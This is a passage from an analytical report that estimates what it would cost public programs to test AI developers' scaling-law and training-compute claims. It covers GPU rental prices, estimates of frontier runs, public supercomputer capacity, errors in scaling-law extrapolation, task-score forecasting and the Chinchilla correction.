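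Buyers in a hurry may pay more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, plus part of a second one. If the whole sum were for the first data center, the rate would be $5.70 an hour per H100 equivalent. The real rate must be lower, but Epoch AI thinks it may still include a large premium.

Owning chips can be cheaper than renting them. At the time of their study, Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and would supply about 240 million GPU-hours if it ran continuously for five years, which works out to 94 pence per GPU-hour before electricity and staff.

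Lower-precision arithmetic also cuts the cost. An H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 1,979 teraFLOP/s (about 2e15 FLOP/s), twice its 16-bit speed. If utilization stayed the same, 1e26 FLOP would take 35 million GPU-hours and cost about $70 million. The actual saving is usually smaller because some parts of training still need higher precision. The saving also depends on the chip. In backslashN's discussion thread, Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit advantage at 4.4 times on Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

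A tester who switches to 8-bit arithmetic to save money also changes the training recipe, and would first have to show on small runs that the change doesn't affect the loss. The use of 8-bit arithmetic also makes it harder to estimate a developer's costs from its reported compute. Two companies could each report 1e26 FLOP but have paid very different amounts because one used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the run and the other did not.

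The formula covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually costs more for the same number of operations, because the model generates many attempts at each task, which tends to use the chips less efficiently.

### How large frontier runs are

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of more than 30 large models released up to mid-2025. The table lists a few of its estimates and what each run would cost at $2 per H100-hour.

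| Model | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 FLOP | Low precision | $29 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 FLOP | High precision | $53 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 FLOP | Low precision | $89 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 FLOP | Speculative | $210 million |
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 FLOP | High precision | $640 million |

When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Any cost based on such an estimate has the same error.

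Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't independently confirm the conversion to dollars. In the passage that Willison reproduced, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP converts to $47 million, which is consistent with that statement, but Epoch AI based its estimate on Anthropic's comments about the cost.

Outsiders have mostly estimated the training compute of 2026's largest models from the hardware each developer had. Some used this method to estimate that Anthropic's Mythos took between 5e26 and 1e27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, an Amazon campus built for Anthropic in Indiana had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A third of the campus, running for three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization, would deliver about 7e26 FLOP. Anthropic could have used that much, but it says most of its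 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP, which suggests that it often used much less. Mythos may be an exception.

After that statement, Nesov used a figure of 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, another of Anthropic's largest models. He now expects the company's next big pretraining run, due to start in January 2027, to take around 1.5e27 FLOP. He had previously expected 6e27 in 8-bit arithmetic, and the size of that revision indicates how little outsiders know.

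Other developers' models may have taken more compute than Anthropic's. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), though he says the company doesn't have its peers' training data. A reasonable range for the largest runs of 2026 is therefore 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP, or $140 million to $1.4 billion. Some models at or near the frontier probably took less.

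### Months on public machines, centuries on academic ones

The table shows how long the run would take on each public machine at 4e14 useful FLOP/s per chip. These times assume that a single run gets every chip without interruption, which no public program currently offers.

| Machine | H100-generation chips | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's five centers combined | 1,360 | 7 months | 5.8 years | 58 years |
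| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 53 days | 17 months | 15 years |
| Alps | 10,752 | 27 days | 9 months | 7 years |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| A planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

The NAIRR row is hypothetical, since the chips are in different places and training across them would be very inefficient. The gigafactory will probably have faster chips than H100s, so the times shown for it are likely overestimates.

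JUPITER could therefore complete a run of 1e26 FLOP in about four months if all its other users stopped work. None of the existing machines could complete 1e27 FLOP in a useful amount of time. Ordinary awards provide far less compute than either run would need. A British award of a million GPU-hours (1.4e24 FLOP) is worth about $2 million at the rental price used here, and a 1e26 run would need about 70 such awards.

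A typical academic group has much less. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, about 60% of them doctoral students. Most could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped could for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s. Some waited two or three days for GPUs, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread a job over several machines. That would seriously limit a scaling test, because larger models don't fit on one machine.

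The survey is small, and the team found its respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth. Its figures are more than two years old. But its estimate of academic compute access would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for academics to be able to attempt a frontier run.

The same study estimates what a small group can train. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on newer software and calculated that four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days. Pythia-6.9B, the largest model they tested, would take the same four GPUs 170 days.

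Pythia-1B took about 1.8e21 FLOP to train. A 1e26 FLOP run is more than 50,000 times as large and would take four H100s about 2,000 years. An academic group can train the smallest few models on a scaling curve by itself, but it needs a public machine for anything much above 1e22 FLOP.

### Why a test costs more than one run

A tester who wants to check a scaling law needs a series of runs, and the largest one determines most of the bill. If each run uses r times as much compute as the one before, a long series costs approximately:

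total compute = largest run × r/(r − 1)

If each run in a scaling series uses ten times the compute of the one before, the whole series costs 1.11 times as much as the largest run. At $2 per GPU-hour, a series from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP would cost about $154 million, including $139 million for the largest run. With threefold steps, the series costs 1.5 times as much as the largest run, and with twofold steps it costs twice as much.

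A tester therefore saves about 90% of the money by stopping one tenfold step earlier. How much accuracy this loses is a separate question, but no other design decision affects the price of a test as much.

The smaller runs cost more if the tester doesn't know the best way to split compute between parameters and data. The usual method is to train several models with the same compute but different splits and see which does best. If each scale uses ten times the compute of the one below it, training five models at every scale below the largest adds 56% to the cost of the largest run, compared with 11% for one model per scale.

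Tuning can cost even more. Without the developer's full recipe, a tester has to search for a learning rate, batch size and data mixture that work instead of copying them, because a model trained with poor settings isn't a valid test of the developer's claim. Fifty tuning runs at 1e24 FLOP each would add half the cost of a 1e26 FLOP run.

Developers also spend heavily on experiments before a big run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". A public tester would have at least as much reason to be careful, since it would probably get only one attempt.

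Some training runs fail. When a chip breaks, the team usually loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. A software bug, or a training loss that starts rising and doesn't come back down, can force the team to go back weeks or start again. Developers rarely publish how much compute they lose this way, so any allowance for it is a guess.

Two training runs with the same recipe don't end with the same loss, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are partly random. When the disputed difference in loss is only a few hundredths, the tester needs to know how large this variation is. Repeating the small runs is cheap and gives a rough estimate, but repeating the largest run would double the bill.

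A tester with a good recipe could sensibly spend about half the budget on the largest run and the rest on the series, tuning, failures and repeats. On that basis, a test up to 1e26 FLOP costs about $280 million at $2 an hour, or $360 million after the price rise of early 2026. These figures exclude salaries and data storage. A tester without a good recipe may need more.

### What developers have and spend

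Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the five largest frontier developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
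| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid because the company disclosed its total power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and mostly uses Nvidia chips. A second calculation from its reported cloud spending gave almost the same result. Anthropic's figure is weaker because it depends largely on an internal OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI might have had reasons to understate or overstate its rival's size.

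Isambard-AI has about 0.3% as much capacity as OpenAI had a year ago. At the utilization assumed above, OpenAI's whole fleet could have completed 1e26 FLOP in about 40 hours.

Spending has grown at a similar pace. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Financial Times figures, summarized in Willison's *359 posts tagged “anthropic”*, put Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion, or $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing power, which implies spending of about $9.9 billion. Both sets of numbers may ultimately come from Anthropic, so their agreement is evidence of consistency more than accuracy. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

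For a test, public budgets should be compared with the cost of a final training run rather than developers' total spending, most of which goes to other things. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to run models for customers, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, the $655 million NSF requested for all its AI work in fiscal 2027 would last about six days, and the $140 million for a training run would last about 31 hours.

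A tester could in principle repeat a run for much less than the developer spent to get there, because it has no customers to serve and does not need to discover a new recipe. The saving depends on getting the recipe, which the developer paid for experiments to find. A public team that had to rediscover it would face much of the same expense.

### Can a public test keep up?

Governments already spend enough on comparable projects to make a large public run plausible. A test up to 1e26 FLOP would cost $280 million, which is less than twice the $152 million that NSF and Nvidia are putting into OMAI and much less than the cost of the supercomputer Britain plans to open fully in 2029–30. Governments could rent the chips instead of building anything. The test would need 32,000 H100s for three months, less than 0.2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of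 2025, though a government would have to outbid companies for them.

The result would also stay useful for some time, because scaling laws are supposed to hold over many factors of ten in compute. If an open recipe followed its predicted curve from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP, that would still be evidence about scaling after the frontier had moved to 1e27. The project would also leave behind a large open model and its checkpoints, which other researchers could study without paying to train it again.

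However, the frontier may move faster than any public program can follow. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year, though it cautions that data on closed models is thin after early 2025. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so at fourfold growth the cost of a frontier run roughly triples annually. If a frontier run costs $140 million in 2026, its equivalent would cost about $430 million in 2027, $1.3 billion in 2028 and $4 billion in 2029. By the time a government received a machine ordered for today's frontier, the frontier would be dozens of times larger.

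Growth may not continue at this rate. Transformer reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. In the same article, Josh You said that a 1e27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, which in early 2025 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He did not expect one until 2027. Developers have since acquired far more chips, so this constraint has eased. But Epoch AI expects the companies' growth to slow within a few years, once they use most of the world's AI chips and can expand only as fast as manufacturers make more.

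Changing recipes are a harder problem than rising compute. In an Anthropic video for investors that Willison transcribed, cofounder Tom Brown says the company keeps finding more efficient methods, which it calls compute multipliers, and their effects stack. Nesov guesses that multipliers worth about 3x became available to Anthropic in 2026, after it had pretrained Fable 5.0. If so, a public team that received Fable 5.0's recipe today and took a year to repeat the run would be testing a method Anthropic had already replaced.

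Such a test would still show whether Anthropic's claim about Fable was true. It would be weaker evidence about the next model, particularly if the new methods work differently at different scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small runs, or even make them worse, and become more valuable as compute increases. Testers can't assume that a multiplier measured cheaply at 1e23 FLOP will hold at 1e26.

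A public program can't repeat each new frontier model, because its budget would have to triple every year. A single large test of whether small runs predict big ones is still possible. A government that wanted such a test should rent the chips, use a recipe it can publish, and accept that the run will be somewhat behind the frontier by the time it ends. Building a machine for the purpose would delay the result past the years in which it would be most valuable.

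### Budgets and the claims they could test

The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, a price of $2 per GPU-hour, and half of each budget spent on the largest run. At the higher prices of 2026, the runs would be about a quarter smaller. The tests in each row are in addition to those possible in the row above.

| Budget | Largest run | Model of similar size | Claims it could test | Comparable public spending |
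|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.6e23 FLOP | About half of the smallest Llama 3 model | Whether loss follows a scaling law for an open recipe; which of two published recipes is more efficient in small runs | Half the value of a one-million-GPU-hour award |
| $10 million | 3.6e24 FLOP | Qwen-2 | The same claims for several recipes and at larger scales; whether scores climb steadily with reinforcement learning, if the tasks and graders are public | Somewhat less than the value of Britain's 2026 open access call |
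| $100 million | 3.6e25 FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B | Whether small runs can predict the loss of a run larger than GPT-4 | Two-thirds of OMAI's funding |
| $1 billion | 3.6e26 FLOP | Grok-3, or Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0 | Whether a scaling law holds up to the 2026 frontier; whether a stated amount of compute is enough to train a particular 2026 model | Britain's planned expansion of AIRR |
| $10 billion | 3.6e27 FLOP | More than twice Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large run | The same claims for the largest runs expected in 2027 | Roughly half of the EU's gigafactory fund |

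Existing science agencies could afford the first three rows, and open recipes are available for all of them. The $1 billion row would need a decision by a national government, and most of its value depends on whether a developer is willing to share its recipe.

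## Testing large-scale claims from smaller training runs

A tester who can't afford a frontier-scale run has to extrapolate from a scaling series of smaller runs. Developers plan their own runs this way, and it often works. But the extrapolation can fail even when the small runs show no sign of a problem, and the risk depends heavily on what the tester wants to know.

### Designing, tuning and fitting the series

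The tester first chooses the sizes of the training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recommend a few well-separated sizes over many similar ones. This makes sense because α is the slope of a line on a logarithmic chart, and runs far apart in size determine a slope better than runs close together.

Many series of training runs use the same ratio of tokens to parameters throughout, often 20 tokens per parameter, which is fine for forecasting a larger model with that ratio. But as the models in such a series grow, the loss from too few parameters and the loss from too little data shrink at nearly the same rate, so the fit can determine only their sum. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that such a series leaves the separate coefficients of these two terms very uncertain when their exponents are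 nearly equal. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run, and testing a claim about such a model requires a series with more than one ratio.

Every run needs tuning, because a scaling law describes the best loss achievable at each size. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. With four combinations of settings per size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of each run also cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

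Small models need the most tuning, but they also take the least compute to tune. About 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

To fit the formula, a program starts from a guess at E, A and α, measures how far the curve lies from the observed losses, and adjusts the guess until no small change improves the fit. It can get stuck on a poor answer, so researchers usually start it from hundreds or thousands of guesses and keep the best result. The tester then uses the curve to predict the loss of a larger run that was left out of the fit.

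In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) searched 435 small models for good settings and kept four sizes between 11 million and 411 million parameters. They then fitted a formula with four constants to five runs, four with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 320. They used it to predict the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with 20 tokens per parameter and a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with 640. Training each of these larger models took more than 200 times as much compute as the five small runs together, and both predictions were within 0.7% of the measured loss.

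That is impressive, but 0.7% is less precise than it sounds. On the invented curve used earlier, 0.7% of the loss at 1e23 FLOP is about 0.014, roughly the gain from 30% more compute. The compute comparison also leaves out the 435 models in the search. The test was not completely blind either, because the team had already compared its small-run trend with models of both target sizes while choosing its settings.

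### How the error grows

Suppose the tester knows E exactly but gets α wrong by δ. Each tenfold step multiplies the removable loss (the part above E) by 10^(−α). After k steps beyond the largest run, the predicted removable loss is therefore off by a factor of

10^(kδ)

With δ = 0.005 and three steps, the factor is 10^0.015, an error of about 3.5%. The last column of the table converts the three-step error into compute, using the invented curve's α of 0.15.

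| Error in α | After one step | After two steps | After three steps | Three-step error in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.3 times |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 1.6 times |
| 0.02 | 4.7% | 9.6% | 15% | 2.5 times |

At 1e26 FLOP the removable loss on the invented curve is 0.126, so a 3.5% error in it is only about 0.004. The errors in compute are much larger because the curve is nearly flat at that point. An extrapolation can therefore be accurate enough to forecast a model's loss but too rough to show whether a developer used 1e26 or 2e26 FLOP.

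The formula also somewhat understates the error, because it assumes that the curve is exactly right at the largest run. A line fitted to a whole series pivots around the middle of the series. For runs from 1e20 to 1e23 FLOP, the middle is four and a half orders of magnitude below 1e26, and an error of 0.005 in α becomes a 5.3% error in the prediction.

An error of 0.005 is easy to make. With four runs spaced a factor of ten apart on the invented curve, poor tuning that raises the largest run's loss by 0.014 is enough to cause it. The fitted curve is then too flat, and the developer's real result looks implausibly good. Poor tuning of the smallest run makes the curve too steep, so an honest developer appears to have missed its target. The smallest run's loss would have to be about 0.04 too high to cause an equally large error, but small models are the ones testers are most likely to tune badly.

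In practice, the tester must estimate E as well. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that this adds uncertainty, and that errors in E, A and α are linked. A fit with too high an E can still pass close to every observed loss if its α is also larger. The table compares the invented curve with another that flattens sooner.

| Compute | Loss with E = 1.70, α = 0.150 | Loss with E = 1.80, α = 0.187 | Difference |
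|---|---|---|---|
| 1e21 FLOP | 2.408 | 2.412 | 0.004 |
| 1e22 FLOP | 2.201 | 2.198 | −0.004 |
| 1e23 FLOP | 2.055 | 2.058 | 0.004 |
| 1e24 FLOP | 1.951 | 1.968 | 0.017 |
| 1e25 FLOP | 1.878 | 1.909 | 0.031 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 1.826 | 1.871 | 0.045 |

If repeated runs with the same recipe differ in loss by 0.005, a tester whose series ends at 1e23 FLOP can't tell these curves apart. But reaching a loss of 1.871 takes 1e26 FLOP on the flatter curve and only 1.3e25 on the other, about an eighth as much.

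Another run at 1e24 FLOP would probably distinguish the curves, but it would take ten times the compute of the previous largest run. A run at 1e20 FLOP would give some of the same information with far less compute. With that run included in the fit, the best curve with E = 1.80 would miss some of the losses by about 0.008 instead of 0.004. The small run helps only if the tester has tuned it well and the same law holds at that size.

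Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in real runs. They fitted several laws, each to a different sample of 128 runs, and the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values of E. They also compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the network's internal values in a steady range. One position did better at every size they explored. When they let each position have its own E, the extrapolated curves crossed and the other position did better at larger sizes, but when they assumed a common E, the first stayed ahead. Their prediction for large models therefore depended on an assumption about E that they couldn't test with the small runs.

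Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far equally good fits can diverge. They fitted a five-constant formula to scaling series from four published studies by the usual method, then searched for other fits that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most extreme of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Part of the spread arose because the usual method had stopped short of the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

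These are the extremes, so a typical forecast should do better, as the one by Gadre and colleagues did. But a tester who publishes only one curve hides the range. Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm searches the possible values of the constants, discards regions that cannot fit well, and gives guaranteed upper and lower limits for the predictions of all near-best fits. If a developer's reported loss falls between those limits, the tester has no evidence against it.

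### How much the fitting choices matter

Li and colleagues studied the same problem by looking at the many small decisions a researcher makes before getting a curve. Of the 51 papers they surveyed, 45 fitted a formula, but only 28 described how, and only 29 described how they evaluated the models. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50, and a majority reported no meaningful check of the fitted formula.

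The team then made the decisions in different ways to see what changed. They used three sets of training runs:

- 245 losses that an earlier team had recovered from a chart in the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues;
- models of 5 million to 901 million parameters from the group that had reconciled the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws;
- their own models, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The result depended on every choice the team varied: the formula, learning rate, range of model sizes, method of counting parameters, use of checkpoints from the middle of training, starting guesses, measure of misfit and fitting program. Using one learning rate for all sizes, instead of tuning it for each, changed the law dramatically, as did removing models with more than about 100 million parameters. When the team kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio under the fitted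 law was below 18 for large models, and when it kept only runs with at least 22, the optimal ratio was above 22.

Perhaps the most worrying result concerned the starting guesses. When Li and colleagues fitted the losses from the 2022 chart starting from the published values, the program returned almost exactly the published law. A search from 4,500 different starting points found a law that fitted the data better. A tester who begins with the developer's own numbers may therefore confirm them only because the program never searched far from them.

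These disagreements are mainly about the best split between parameters and data, and forecasts of loss are less fragile. Gadre and colleagues found that anything from 10 to 80 tokens per parameter gave roughly the best loss for the compute, so a scaling law can give the wrong split and still predict the loss well. This may also explain why two papers seem to disagree about whether it matters how parameters are counted. Li and colleagues found that leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, could change the law substantially. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting and found little difference, but they judged the results by loss.

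Li and colleagues propose a checklist of details that every scaling study should report. A public program could also require testers to file their choices before the large run finishes. Otherwise a tester could keep trying reasonable-looking fits until one contradicted a developer's claim they disliked or supported one they favored.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Even a perfect fit describes only the recipe that the tester used. If a new recipe has a different exponent from the old one, its compute multiplier m changes with scale:

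m(C) ∝ C^((α_new − α_old)/α_old)

Suppose α is 0.15 for the old recipe and 0.16 for the new one, with the same E. Then m grows by 17% with every tenfold increase in compute. If the new recipe reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at 1e23 FLOP, it reduces it by a factor of 2.4 at 1e26. But the exponents differ by only 0.01, which is about the size of ordinary fitting errors, so a small series could easily miss the difference.

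The main experimental evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed modern components from a small model, its efficiency fell by less than a factor of 10 in total. They then trained models of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to compare the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

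Extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical compute budget in 2023, the team estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and that changing how developers split compute between parameters and data contributed a further factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total to about 3,360.

The direction of this result is credible, but the figure of 352 is very uncertain. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model would have taken about 1e17 FLOP, so the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. When the team varied the exponent gap by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still explained most of the gain. The team also admits that better LSTM settings could narrow the gap.

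In the same study, however, transformers with and without four improvements made since 2017 had nearly identical exponents, so small runs would have measured the value of those improvements fairly well. Testers should still compare complete recipes, because multiplying the separate gains from each component predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, while the actual combination gave 7.9.

In his November 2026 article for the research organization Forethought, Davidson considers how developers could measure such improvements, using numbers he stresses are all made up. In one example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and 4 at 1e25. In another, a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so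 the new recipe appears to cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3. If the company instead trains a model on the new recipe with 1e25 FLOP, the old recipe would need 2.5e25 to match it, so the factor is 2.5.

Davidson concludes that the bias is small for companies that compare recipes every few months, because their compute changes little in between. An outsider working at a thousandth of the developer's scale doesn't have this advantage. The best way to guard against the bias is to measure m at several scales and check whether it rises with scale. Davidson also wants companies to publish results from new recipes trained at the previous year's scale. That would give outsiders a value of m near the frontier, though they would have to trust the developer's figures.

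### From loss to task performance

Predicting task performance from small runs is harder than predicting loss. Gadre and colleagues first predicted loss from compute, then task error from loss. Using 20 times less compute than it took to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they predicted that model's average error rate on 17 tasks almost exactly. When they removed the largest model from the fit, the prediction was off by about 11%. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, they were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data.

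Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the strongest wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

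The team measured how closely scores on each question correlated with compute in five families of models. On one set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the team measured the probability relative to those of the wrong answers. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlation further. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with compute.

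Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, take a more optimistic view. This team, at Apple, skipped loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side of the formula, accuracy rises from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and then 84%. This pattern matches the S-shaped curves the team saw on several benchmarks. The study covered 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 12 benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and predicted the results of larger runs with an average error of about 2 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the direct formula's average error was about a third of that of two-stage methods.

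The Apple results are compatible with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because averaging over a whole benchmark smooths out much of the erratic behavior of single questions. Apple's forecasting problem was also easier than its model sizes suggest, since its largest run used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The team excluded scores close to random guessing and warns that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. Even so, its forecast for grade-school mathematics problems was off by nearly 6 points.

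Claims about abilities that small models lack altogether are the hardest to test with smaller runs. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs and found that a model typically learns to predict each token in a short burst. Total loss falls smoothly because these bursts happen at different times. Models could learn tasks in a similar way, although the study measured only tokens. A curve fitted to total loss predicts how much a model will learn but not which things it will learn next.

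Loss also becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities when the training data change. Lourie and colleagues report that models with equal loss have about the same abilities if the data stay fixed. But in the Apple study, models trained only on ordinary web text did no better than chance on mathematics and programming. A tester without the developer's data mixture could therefore match the developer's loss on some common text and still produce a model with different strengths.

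### Reinforcement learning

The Apple team fitted its formula to pretrained models and warned that later training could change the relation. Testing reinforcement learning requires a separate series of training runs, and the tester can make each run smaller by training for fewer steps or starting from a smaller model.

Training for fewer steps is safer because the starting model stays the same, and a single long run provides many points on the curve. The difficulty is seeing the ceiling. Consider a model whose score will eventually level off at 70%. In this invented example, the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale agree to within about a quarter of a point between 300 and 3,000 steps:

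| Training steps | Score if it levels off at 70% | Score on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 22% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 35% |
| 3,000 | 48% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 63% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 67% | 85% |

Microsoft claims that MAI-Thinking-1 improved log-linearly over thousands of steps. This could be true of the steps Microsoft measured and still be weak evidence about a run ten times as long. A tester would have to either continue the run until the curve began to bend or check only the range that Microsoft reported.

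Starting from a smaller model saves more compute, but small models may fail at nearly all the tasks a developer uses for its largest ones, and a model that never completes a task earns no reward and learns nothing from it. Switching to easier tasks would change the recipe being tested. With the original tasks, a flat curve may only mean that the starting model was too weak.

### What runs 10, 100 and 1,000 times smaller can test

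The table covers claims about a run of 1e26 FLOP, for a tester who has the developer's recipe and tunes each run well. The entries on stated compute come from the two invented curves that were hard to tell apart. The other entries are judgments based on the studies above.

| Claim about the large run | Series up to 1e25 FLOP | Series up to 1e24 FLOP | Series up to 1e23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reached a stated loss | Testable | Testable, unless the dispute is over a few hundredths | Only a large discrepancy would show |
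| Its recipe is more efficient than an older one | Testable | Testable if the advantage is steady across the series | Testable only for small runs |
| It took a stated amount of compute | Could expose an error of about 2 times | About 3 times | About 8 times |
| It reached a stated average score on many familiar tasks | Testable before reinforcement learning | Doubtful | Not testable |
| It reached a stated score on one hard task | Sometimes, if smaller models already do well | Not testable | Not testable |
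| It gained a new ability | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable |

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit in the table because its result depends on the starting model and the number of steps as well as total compute. A run with a tenth of the steps is a reasonable test if the score has begun to level off by then. With a hundredth or a thousandth of the steps, the tester can check only the early part of the curve.

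The judgments about the largest runs rely on much smaller experiments. Apple's biggest run used about 4e22 FLOP, 2,500 times less than 1e26 FLOP. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 suggests that longer extrapolations can succeed, though outsiders could not check the forecast.

The largest British awards could support a series of training runs up to 1e24 FLOP, and the tester should leave the largest run out of the fit to check the forecast. If a curve fitted to runs up to 1e23 FLOP mispredicts the loss at 1e24 by much more than repeated runs differ, and better tuning doesn't close the gap, there is no point in extrapolating to 1e26. The error would also be evidence against any claim that this recipe scales predictably. If the forecast succeeds, the tester can extrapolate with more confidence, but should still publish the full range of curves that fit the data.

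## Independent scaling tests that have been carried out

Researchers outside the large developers have tested published scaling results several times, usually with far less compute than the developers used. More recently, an open project has published forecasts of its own large runs before they finished. Only a few of these projects ran on public machines.

### OpenAI's 2020 law and DeepMind's correction

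In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published a law for dividing a compute budget, C, between parameters and data. Under this law, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow as about C^0.5.

With a thousand times more compute, the optimal model under OpenAI's scaling law has 155 times as many parameters and trains on 6.5 times as many tokens. Under DeepMind's law, both increase about 32 times. The difference mattered in practice because OpenAI's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024).

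DeepMind had enough compute to test which scaling law worked better. It trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used the results to design a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. Training it took about 5.9e23 FLOP, which would cost around $820,000 at the rates used earlier, less than a third of the value of the largest award in Britain's 2026 open access call.

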